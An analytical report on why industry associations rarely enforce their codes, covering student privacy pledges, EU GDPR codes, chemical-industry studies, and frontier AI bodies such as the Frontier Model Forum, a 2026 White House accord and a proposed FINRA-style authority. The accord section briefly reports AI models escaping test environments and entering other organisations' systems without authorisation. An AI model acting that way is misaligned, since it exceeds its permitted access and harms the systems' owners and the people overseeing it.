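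The Student Privacy Pledge relied on the law against deception from the start. According to THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge*, the pledge's website explained that signing was a public statement of a company's practices, and that the FTC could act against a company that contradicted it. Nobody tested this for the first eight years.

The pledge's wording would have made a test difficult. Ferrari, writing in 2021 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that a revised version left important terms undefined. For example, it excluded "de-identified" data without defining de-identification. A company might replace a student's name with an ID number, keep the rest of a sensitive profile and argue that the pledge no longer applied. A company could also sign because one of its products was made for schools, even though the pledge didn't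 cover its other products. Ferrari added that the Forum apparently had no system for regularly checking signatories.

The Forum was reluctant to delist companies. In 2018 it put the College Board, which runs the SAT university admissions test, "under review" after an investigation found that the College Board was selling student data. It reinstated the College Board a year later. In 2020 Consumer Reports found that the College Board was sending student data to advertising platforms, but the Forum left it on the list, according to The 74's *Illuminate Ed Pulled from ‘Student Privacy Pledge’ After Massive Data Breach*. New York's attorney general and education department settled with the College Board for $750,000 in February 2024 under the state's student privacy law (Wilson Sonsini's *Time to Hit the Books for Student Privacy Compliance* (2024)).

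The Forum argued that a delisted company would no longer be bound by the pledge, which could leave students with less protection. That is true, and the NAI could make the same argument for keeping Outlogic as a member. But a signatory that knows the organiser doesn't want to remove it has little to fear from breaking its promises.

### Illuminate Education

Illuminate Education sold software that schools used to track grades, attendance and behaviour. When it signed the pledge in 2016, it wrote on its blog that this would "give parents and educators confidence that data privacy safeguards are in place". In January 2020 and February 2021, a security contractor warned it that many accounts on an internal server appeared inactive and that many passwords never expired. Illuminate didn't fully adopt the contractor's recommendations until after it was hacked.

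The hackers got in on December 28, 2021, using the access key of an employee who had left years earlier. Over the next 11 days they copied hundreds of database backups, which Illuminate hadn't encrypted. A monitoring tool flagged 44 suspicious events, but nobody at Illuminate looked at its findings, according to the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. The stolen records included students' disabilities and disciplinary histories. The FTC later put the number of students affected at 10.1 million.

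The Future of Privacy Forum opened a review and asked Illuminate whether it had encrypted all its student data. Illuminate "would not state" that it had, according to the Forum's *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge*. In August 2022, Illuminate became the first company removed from the pledge, and the Forum referred the case to the FTC and the attorneys general of California and New York. Illuminate said it was disappointed.

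Doug Levin, who runs a school cybersecurity organisation, told The 74 that the Forum considered delisting companies only after national media had exposed them. He thought it had acted to protect the pledge's reputation and didn't expect stricter enforcement. The known cases fit his account, since the College Board's review and Illuminate's delisting both followed public exposure. But the Forum ran no regular checks of its own, so it would have learned of most breaches of the pledge through public exposure even if it had wanted to be strict.

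### Did the regulators use the pledge?

All three authorities that received the referral eventually acted, as did Connecticut. In November 2025, more than three years after the delisting, Illuminate agreed to pay the three states $5.1 million. The FTC announced its own settlement the next month.

| Authority | Outcome | Payment | Use of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Settlement, November 2025 | $1.7 million | Listed first among Illuminate's promises about security |
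| California | Settlement, November 2025 | $3.25 million | Cited as a fact, but not as a separate claim |
| Connecticut | Settlement, November 2025 | $150,000 | Not mentioned in the state's announcement |
| FTC | Final order, June 2026 | None | Not mentioned in the official summary of the charges |

New York came closest to enforcing the pledge. Its settlement with Illuminate quotes the security promise and the 2016 blog post. New York found that Illuminate had engaged in deceptive practices, which Illuminate neither admitted nor denied. The blog post was useful evidence because it showed that Illuminate expected the pledge to influence parents and schools, which is close to what the FTC means by "material".

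But New York could rely on promises more specific than the pledge, which required a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect student data. Illuminate's contracts with New York school districts required it to encrypt the data and automatically shut down departed employees' accounts. The hackers had used a departed employee's key to take unencrypted data, so it would be hard to argue that Illuminate had kept either promise. New York also found violations of its education law, which applied to Illuminate whether or not it had signed anything.

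California sued Illuminate for false advertising, among other things. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mentions that Illuminate had posted about signing the pledge and that the Forum had dropped the company, but the false advertising claim refers generally to Illuminate's statements about security. A law firm's summary, Regulatory Oversight's *Key Takeaways From California, Connecticut, and New York's $5.1M Settlement* (2025), reports that Illuminate falsely claimed to comply with the pledge after being dropped, but California's complaint doesn't allege that.

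The FTC based its case against Illuminate on unfairness and on more specific promises. According to the Federal Register (2025), it alleged that Illuminate had unfairly failed to secure student data and had misrepresented both its security and how quickly it would tell schools about a breach. The FTC cited Illuminate's contracts and its website, which said that it protected "your data like it's our own". It also alleged that Illuminate had waited nearly two years to notify some school districts.

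The final order requires a security programme and the deletion of unneeded data. After a public comment period in which EPIC, a privacy group, asked for stronger limits, the FTC also barred Illuminate from collecting data it doesn't reasonably need. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education* describes a "striking divergence in regulatory appetite" between the FTC and the states, which had obtained money from the company. Appetite may explain part of the difference, but the states also had laws that let them seek penalties, whereas the FTC generally couldn't have fined Illuminate for a first violation.

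The Forum's referral probably made little difference to whether anyone investigated. New York's education department had opened its inquiry on April 1, 2022, four months before the referral, and the breach was already national news. The payment was also not large for a breach of this size. New York received about a dollar for each of its 1.7 million affected students. By the time Illuminate paid, it belonged to Renaissance Learning, which had bought it three months after the hack.

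The FTC had done the same with Epic Marketplace, relying on the company's own statements to consumers rather than on the NAI's code. A regulator has little reason to argue about what a code means if the company has made a clearer promise on its website or in a contract. A code is most useful to a regulator when it is the only precise promise the company has made, and the Student Privacy Pledge was seldom that precise.

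### PowerSchool and the end of the pledge

The Forum removed a second large company, PowerSchool, in 2025. PowerSchool's software stores student records for many school districts, and the company had confirmed that hackers had stolen personal information about students and teachers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge*, the company appeared not to have used multi-factor authentication, a second check besides the password, on the account the hackers entered. PowerSchool gave the Forum no further information within the standard 30-day review period, so the Forum removed it from the pledge. The announcement doesn't mention a referral to any regulator.

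Illuminate and PowerSchool both withheld information that the Forum needed. A company that expects lawsuits has good reason to do so, because anything it tells the organiser of a pledge could become evidence against it. If it refuses, the worst the organiser can do is delist it. New York's investigators, by contrast, learned which key the hackers had used and how many warnings Illuminate had missed.

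The Forum retired the pledge on April 25, 2025. It explained in *Student Privacy Pledge* that more than 40 states had passed student privacy laws since 2014, which cover companies whether or not they signed the pledge. It asked signatories to stop mentioning the pledge, but said they remained legally bound by it for data collected while they were listed as signatories.

The NAI gave a similar reason for replacing its detailed code. Legislators have since begun to write laws about AI developers' safety frameworks as well. The reason is more convincing for the pledge, because New York had already used its student privacy law against the College Board, and three states used theirs against Illuminate later in 2025. In more than ten years, no regulator is known to have brought a case based on the pledge alone.

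### Approved codes in the European Union

In the US, an association can usually choose whether to act on a breach. The GDPR limits that choice for codes that a data protection authority has approved. Article 40 encourages associations to write codes explaining how the regulation applies to their industry, and a company can use its adherence to an approved code as evidence that it complies with the regulation.

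Under Article 41, an authority must accredit the monitor, which must show that it is independent, has the necessary expertise and has procedures for handling complaints, as SCOPE Europe's *Reflecting on 3 Years as an Accredited Monitoring Body* explains. If a company infringes the code, the monitor must take "appropriate action", which can include suspending or excluding the company, and must tell the authority what it did and why. A monitor that neglects this duty can lose its accreditation or face a fine of up to €10 million, or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover if that is higher.

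This duty is much firmer than the NAI's old procedure, in which every step was discretionary. The FTC could pursue TRUSTe only because TRUSTe had advertised its checks, whereas a European monitor must act even if it has advertised nothing. But the monitor still judges what action is "appropriate", and could decide that a prompt correction is enough, as NAI staff usually did.

The largest test of these rules is the EU Cloud Code of Conduct (EU Cloud CoC), which covers companies that store and process data for others. SCOPE Europe has monitored the code since 2021 under an accreditation from the Belgian data protection authority, the regulator that also fined IAB Europe. More than 1,700 services had declared adherence by the code's fourth anniversary, according to the EU Cloud CoC. SCOPE Europe assesses each service when it joins and every year afterward, and can make extra checks. Anyone,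 customer or not, can complain about a service for free and anonymously.

The EU Cloud CoC's public register, the *List of Adherent Services*, is unusually detailed about routine checks. It shows, for instance, that SCOPE Europe last assessed an Alibaba Cloud service on June 3, 2026, and that the service's adherence was due for renewal a year later. Each entry also gives a level of compliance, which depends on how much evidence the company submitted.

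It is harder to find out what happens when a service fails. SCOPE Europe's account of its first three years and its later *4 years of accreditation* describe its duties and the lessons it has learned, but neither gives the number of complaints, infringements or suspensions. The GDPR requires a monitor to report its actions to the authority but not to the public. IAB Europe, whose consent framework is not an approved code, has published more about its suspensions.

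SCOPE Europe is also the code's secretariat, so it judges cloud companies while helping to run the scheme they belong to. When the Belgian authority accredited SCOPE Europe, it accepted that the organisation was independent. But without figures on infringements, outsiders can't tell whether its dual role has made it lenient.

A second code comes from CISPE, a trade association for cloud infrastructure companies. It lets a company assess its own service and appear on the public register as a "Candidate to the Code" for up to 12 months. Customers who miss the word "candidate" might think the monitor has already checked the service.

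A company that leaves either code, or that a monitor excludes, must still obey the GDPR. Resigning therefore offers less protection than it did for Hikvision, because the data protection authority can still investigate and fine a former signatory. However, it can do so only for breaches of the GDPR, not for breaches of any stricter promise in the code.

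## Why associations rarely punish, and whether members behave better

Unlike the monitors of approved EU codes, most associations can choose whether to punish a member, and they have good reasons not to. Members know this, which affects how seriously they take the code.

### When it pays to break a code

A company that thinks only about money will follow a code if it expects a breach to cost more than it saves. It therefore complies when:

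*p* × *q* × *L* > *S*

Here *p* is the chance that the association detects the breach, *q* is the chance that it punishes a detected breach, *L* is what the company would lose from the sanction, and *S* is what it saves by breaking the rule.

A hypothetical data company could save $2 million by ignoring its association's rule on consent. The association has a 30 per cent chance of catching it, and expulsion would cost the company $10 million in lost business. If the association expelled every member it caught, the company's expected loss would be $3 million, so it would do better to comply. Expelling only half of them would reduce the expected loss to $1.5 million and make the breach profitable. For the expected loss to equal the saving, the association would have to expel about 67 per cent of the members it catches (2 ÷ (0.3 × 10)).

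Stricter enforcement isn't always enough. Even certain expulsion wouldn't deter this company if the chance of detection fell below 20 per cent, or if expulsion cost it only $5 million because few customers cared. Dahua said that losing its SIA membership didn't materially affect its business. If that was true, the threat of expulsion had never given it much reason to follow the code.

Requiring a company to fix a fault only once somebody notices does little to deter breaches, because the company can keep whatever it has saved until then.

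The inequality leaves out other influences on companies, such as worries about regulators and customers. Some breaches are also accidents, as Sonobi's apparently was. A penalty can't deter an accident directly, though it can make a company test its software more carefully.

Deterrence also depends on how likely members think punishment is, so a sanction that nobody hears about deters only the company that receives it. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional government fine for a pollution violation at an American paper mill cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills came to see the regulator as tougher. An association can't expect a letter of caution to have as large an effect, and it loses most of whatever effect there is by keeping the letter private.

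### What the association loses

The most obvious risk of punishing members is losing their dues. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), observed that American trade associations are preoccupied with keeping members, who may quit if pressed to improve. In 1996 the board of the American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical makers, decided to tell one of its committees which members were behind on the council's code. Directors and staff urged those companies to do more, and some reportedly resigned, although the council had still never expelled anyone.

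A company that leaves an association still gets some of what it was paying for. If the association persuades legislators to drop a costly rule, former members benefit too.

The association's code also stops applying to the company. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, pointed out that a company can escape punishment under a voluntary scheme by leaving it. Hikvision seems to have done this. When a company leaves, the remaining members must compete with a rival that no longer bears the cost of following the code.

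Punishing one member may make the others less candid with staff, which is a serious problem for an association that gets most of its information from questionnaires and interviews. An expelled company may also sue, perhaps under antitrust law.

The association bears all these costs, most of them soon after it punishes a member. The main benefit of punishment, a better reputation for the industry, develops slowly and also helps companies that never joined. The association may find it cheaper to improve the industry's image without changing what members do.

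Incentives differ if members' customers want enforcement. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, suspended several companies that missed a 1992 self-assessment deadline. According to Nash, all of them later met the requirements and rejoined. The association terminated three memberships in 1995 and nine more after it introduced on-site audits in 1998.

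The distributors had a commercial reason to accept this. Manufacturers were already inspecting them, each in its own way, and could stop supplying a distributor that did badly, so one audit that satisfied everybody saved the distributors trouble. But the association expelled those 12 companies for refusing to be audited, not for what an audit had found, and it wouldn't release their names.

### One large member in a small association

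If members pay equal dues, expelling one loses an association of 200 companies 0.5 per cent of its dues, and an association of five 20 per cent. Many associations charge larger companies more, so in a group of five the largest might easily pay half. Losing that company could mean dismissing the staff who check the other four. CREST's policy of charging every member the same helps much less in an association this small.

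Losing coverage can be worse for an association than losing money. A code that covers four of an industry's five main companies may still look respectable, but not if the fifth has half the market. Legislators would have less reason to rely on the code, and the remaining members would have less reason to pay for it. The NAI at one point had only two members, so expelling either would have left it with one.

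Another difficulty follows from the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. Large, well-known companies suffer most when their industry has a bad reputation, so they may pay to improve it even if smaller companies contribute nothing. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), gave the chemical maker DuPont as an example. An association therefore often has the most to lose from expelling the company whose support makes it possible.

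A small association can sometimes get around this by letting a regulator do the punishing. US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to check on one another's safety. It had few members and a good reputation for improving safety. According to King and Lenox, it twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute didn't have to expel anybody, and members couldn't escape the commission by resigning from the institute.

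### Responsible Care without sanctions

The best evidence on whether codes change behaviour comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against chemical companies in general. Five years later the American Chemistry Council, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

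Responsible Care originally had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Members had to work towards "ongoing reduction" of waste and pollution but could choose their own targets. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A director of the association described its approach to slow members as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

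King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that US law required from individual plants. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

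Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and type were more likely to be members. Economists call this adverse selection, which happens when a scheme appeals most to the participants its organizers least want. A company with a poor record has more to gain from the good reputation that membership brings, and the association did not check whether members deserved it.

Members also improved slightly more slowly than non-members in the main comparison, by about a ninth of the usual variation in companies' yearly results. After Responsible Care began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about 2.

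These results don't prove that the code made members worse. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could have missed a real effect in either direction. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

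The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the drop came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production, though an association could easily claim credit for it.

Responsible Care may have worked better on matters that emissions data don't capture. Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized member companies, all of which had begun auditing the safety of the firms that transported their chemicals. Most had also involved employees more in community relations. The study had no comparison group, but the finding is plausible, since making demands of a haulier costs a company less than rebuilding its own plant.

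### Do better methods or outside audits change the result?

Companies choose whether to join an association, so it is hard to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between companies that join and those that don't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking at each company's other plants. If political pressure in New Jersey led a company to join Responsible Care, that pressure wouldn't directly change emissions at its Louisiana plant, so any change in emissions there could be an effect of the programme.

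They found no average reduction in pollution, and in some of their tests membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to their size, by 7 to 9 per cent. In a later version with 3,278 plants, they put the average increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9 per cent. Their method assumes that companies don't transfer cleaner technology between plants, which seems optimistic, but such transfers should have made members look better.

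In 2002 the council announced that members would need certification from outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested whether this reduced pollution. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007, according to an earlier draft of the paper. Accredited firms audit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years.

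Certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents either, though serious accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement could be hard to see.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Members improved no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly |
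| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 2,735 plants, 1988–2001 | No average reduction, and an increase in some tests |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Outside certification had no discernible effect on emissions |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Outside certification had no significant effect on accidents |

Andrew King is more positive about the reforms. In the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the industry responded constructively to the 2000 study by adding outside checks and a system for disciplining members. He also cited newer research in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. The article appeared before most members could have shown the effects of certification, so the later studies are better evidence of those effects.

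The result was probably disappointing largely because auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not whether its emissions were low. A company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. In terms of the inequality, certification made it easier to detect a missing procedure, but high emissions weren't a breach.

Outside audits have looked more useful in other programs. Vidovic and colleagues' draft cites two careful studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, cut pollution more than uncertified plants did. Responsible Care modelled its certification on that standard, but companies seek ISO certification because they or their customers want it, whereas the council required its members to get certified to stay in.

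It is harder to tell how much sanctions matter. In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes to see whether weak enforcement attracts worse companies. In another paper that year, Lenox drew on this work and the Responsible Care studies to argue that schemes without explicit penalties are likely to attract poor performers and let members do less after joining. This fits the evidence, but the four programmes were in different industries, with different customers, regulators and compliance costs, so comparing them can't show how much difference an expulsion makes.

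### The missing studies of technology codes

No comparable study of a technology association's code is widely known, including from the years since 2020. Researchers could study chemical companies because the government required every large plant to report its emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and no public register lists every company that a data broker sells to.

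The closest research is on privacy seals. Using a security company's ratings, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Sites with the Better Business Bureau's stricter privacy seal didn't show this pattern. The TRUSTe result looks like the adverse selection in Responsible Care, but TRUSTe was a certifier rather than an association, and comparing sites at one time can't show whether getting a seal changed how a company behaved.

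Stanford's 2011 test measured NAI members' conduct directly, but unlike King and Lenox's study, it didn't include similar companies outside the association or follow members from before they joined. A researcher could now fairly easily run a test that does both, since software can visit thousands of websites, opt out and record which companies keep tracking. Such a test would reveal little about location brokers, whose worst conduct takes place in private contracts.

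### The case for correction instead of punishment

Associations that rarely punish can argue that they get better results by helping members. Their staff can't see most of what happens inside a company. A member that expects punishment will answer their questions narrowly and through its lawyers, while one that expects help may ask whether a new product complies before launching it, which protects customers better than a sanction a year later. The NAI describes its own sanctions as mainly a deterrent for the same reason.

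Disclosure is especially valuable when a fault affects several companies. A member that finds a broken opt-out can fix it without telling anyone, but if the fault is in software that other members also use, the association's staff can warn them only if someone reports it. Meetings between members can also help by spreading good methods and embarrassing companies that are behind, neither of which requires a formal penalty.

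This is a good argument for leniency only when members report their own mistakes. The NAI blurred that distinction by also giving members credit for quickly fixing faults that its own staff had found. A company gains little by coming forward if it can expect the same treatment either way. Epic Marketplace kept its membership after hiding its history sniffing from NAI staff, which must have made honesty look even less worthwhile.

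A cooperative association therefore still needs to punish concealment. Browser makers come fairly close to this with certificate authorities.

To outsiders, an association that quietly corrects faults looks much like one that does nothing, since neither announces sanctions. Associations could help outsiders tell the two apart by publishing a few figures without naming members.

| What to measure | If cooperation works | If the association does little |
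|---|---|---|
| Who finds the faults | Mostly the members themselves | Mostly researchers, journalists and customers |
| How long faults last | Weeks, and less each year | Months or years |
| Members that repeat a fault | Few | Many |
| Members that hide a fault | They receive a sanction | They fare as well as those that report |
| Independent tests | Members do better than similar non-members | Members do no better |

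The independent tests matter most, because an association can't improve their results by changing how it records cases. The number of self-reported faults is less reliable on its own, since it could rise because members have become more honest or more careless.

IAB Europe already publishes some of this. Its audits of how easily people could withdraw consent found problems more often in 2025 than in 2024, although it may have audited worse platforms in 2025. Choosing platforms at random would show whether that explains the increase.

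## Frontier AI industry bodies and their powers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have an association, a pledge with the White House and a plan for a self-regulator. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in all three. The companies are few and very large, so any body they form will find it hard to punish one of them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

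Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. According to the forum's *Membership* page, to join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also commit to taking part in the forum's activities and helping fund its safety work for at least three years.

The forum also looks at an applicant's safety record. The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must provide evidence that it reviews its models' safety throughout their life cycle and that a review can delay or suspend deployment, though it doesn't have to show that a review has ever done so.

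These are conditions for joining. The published criteria include no yearly check like the NAI's, and no consequence for a member that later withdraws its guidelines or stops reviewing its models. The forum's bylaws may allow suspension or expulsion, but none of its widely available documents does. No complaint against a member is publicly known.

Representatives of the member firms sit on the forum's operating board, so a complaint about Google would presumably go to employees of Google and its competitors. If the six members paid equal dues, expelling one would cost the forum a sixth of its dues income.

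In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to warn each other about dangers specific to frontier AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, the agreement covers flaws in models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm. A company that finds a new jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards, can tell the others before somebody tries it on their models.

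The published description mentions no penalty for a member that keeps a discovery to itself. Such a penalty would be hard to enforce, because the other members can't see what a company has found. They could share less with a member that never shares anything, but only if they noticed. If the forum punished members for the flaws they disclosed, they would disclose fewer.

The forum has good reasons to be lenient, and it was set up more to exchange knowledge than to discipline members. A company that left would lose the warnings members share but could keep selling its models. Membership is not evidence to customers that a company still does what it promised when it joined.

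### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign it.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a pledge with four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

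Several signatories had recently had trouble with the first of these. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models went beyond the test environment.

The company controls every layer of oversight. It hires the auditor, and its directors decide whether it has responded adequately to the findings. Other signatories have no role in judging the company, which keeps competitors from ruling on each other, but no one outside the company has to be told if an audit goes badly.

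The accord also doesn't define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them. It could also agree to an audit so narrow that it excludes the biggest risks, and customers might mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound because two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

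Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it came with no enforcement mechanism. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The omission is notable because if a signatory advertised an independent audit that never took place, the FTC could treat the claim as deception, as it did with TRUSTe's skipped yearly checks.

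The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much they had achieved. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump compared the accord to a constitution and that David Sacks, who advises him on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". According to the accord, it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

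The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force in early December. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the task force.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
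| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The dates are an improvement because a journalist can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor. They are much less useful for judging what the auditor does, because the companies set no date for finishing an audit and the board meeting is only an aim. The promises also remain voluntary.

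A company that withdrew from the accord would face no penalty under it, but would probably annoy President Trump, who can make business difficult for an AI company in other ways. The risk of annoying him may be the strongest pressure on the signatories. It isn't a reliable substitute for a penalty, because it depends on whether he cares about a particular breach, and he could also punish a company for something unrelated to safety.

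The Dumfries House Principles, another set of commitments on AI, date only from December 2026, so it is too early to know what happens to anyone who breaks them.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a private authority

The plan for a self-regulator began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models before release. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the developers would fund the body, which could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers.

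Under the plan, developers would submit each model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proven itself, it would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. This requirement would be the most important part of the plan because developers could no longer escape the rules by leaving.

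Days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

Opposition from within the industry contributed to this. 李's Chinese account of the negotiations, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly objected to the government's plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action.

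OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

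The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. It would also work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. This last task could be valuable, because a promise to run particular tests by a fixed date is much easier to enforce than a promise to test a model "thoroughly".

Certified auditors could also fix the weakness Desai identified in the White House accord. The authority could require an auditor to disclose its business with a developer, or refuse to certify a firm that had designed the controls it was assessing. However, the developers would pay both the auditors and the authority.

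In September the working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some of the group's members doubted it had the resources to do all the testing needed. Without its own testers, the authority would depend on results from a government centre or from auditors the developers had hired.

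The group was also discussing who should lead the authority, and according to 李, the names included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list. Leaders like these would make the authority harder to dismiss as a front for the companies, but their reputations wouldn't give them the right to see a developer's test results.

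Membership was undecided too. The planners didn't expect to assess Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round, though the standards might cover these companies if their models became capable enough. It isn't clear how the authority could apply standards to a company that didn't agree to them, and Meta would have good reason to refuse if it still opposed the idea.

Stan reported in September that the authority's enforcement powers had not yet been set out. By early December, there was no public sign that the authority had launched or published any such powers. The founders are still within their own timetable, but it is not yet clear what would happen to a member that broke the rules, or whether the authority will have members in the ordinary sense.

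### What FINRA can do to a broker

FINRA was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It appeals to AI developers because it is a private non-profit that the industry funds. But it is also a self-regulatory organisation in the strongest sense, because a federal statute gives it rule-making and disciplinary powers, and a government agency, the SEC, supervises how it uses them.

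US securities law generally requires a firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. Entrust similarly lost most of its business when browsers stopped trusting its certificates. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel almost any one of them with little harm to itself.

Resigning from FINRA does little to protect a firm from discipline, because FINRA can still file a complaint about the firm's earlier conduct for two years after it leaves. If the Security Industry Association had such a rule and had used it, Hikvision's resignation wouldn't have ended the case.

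FINRA also has far more power to find out what happened. Its examiners inspect members' records, and its investigators can demand documents and sworn testimony from firms and the people who work for them. If someone refuses, FINRA can bar them from working for any member. By contrast, PowerSchool could decline to answer the Future of Privacy Forum's questions and lose only its place on a list.

A panel hears each disputed case. The losing side can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC must also approve most changes to FINRA's rules, so the largest brokers can't simply write a rule that shuts out smaller rivals.

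FINRA brings hundreds of disciplinary cases in a typical year, and it bars individuals far more often than it expels firms. A bar works well against someone who would otherwise move to a competitor and carry on. FINRA can also order firms to pay fines and repay customers, as it did with Robinhood, a share-trading app.

In June 2021, FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million, the largest penalty it had ever imposed, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million over misleading information, outages and poor checks on who could trade options. In March 2025, FINRA fined two Robinhood companies another $26 million for failures that included weak checks against money laundering, and ordered $3.75 million in payments to customers.

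FINRA kept Robinhood as a member throughout, even though the firm had broken its rules on a large scale and FINRA had thousands of other members. Expulsion would have disrupted millions of customers, and Google took years to remove Symantec's certificates from Chrome for much the same reason. FINRA could instead impose fines, which were much more painful than a letter but much less drastic than closing the business.

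FINRA's power to expel also depends on the government. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought a private body probably couldn't force a company out of a regulated industry on its own authority.

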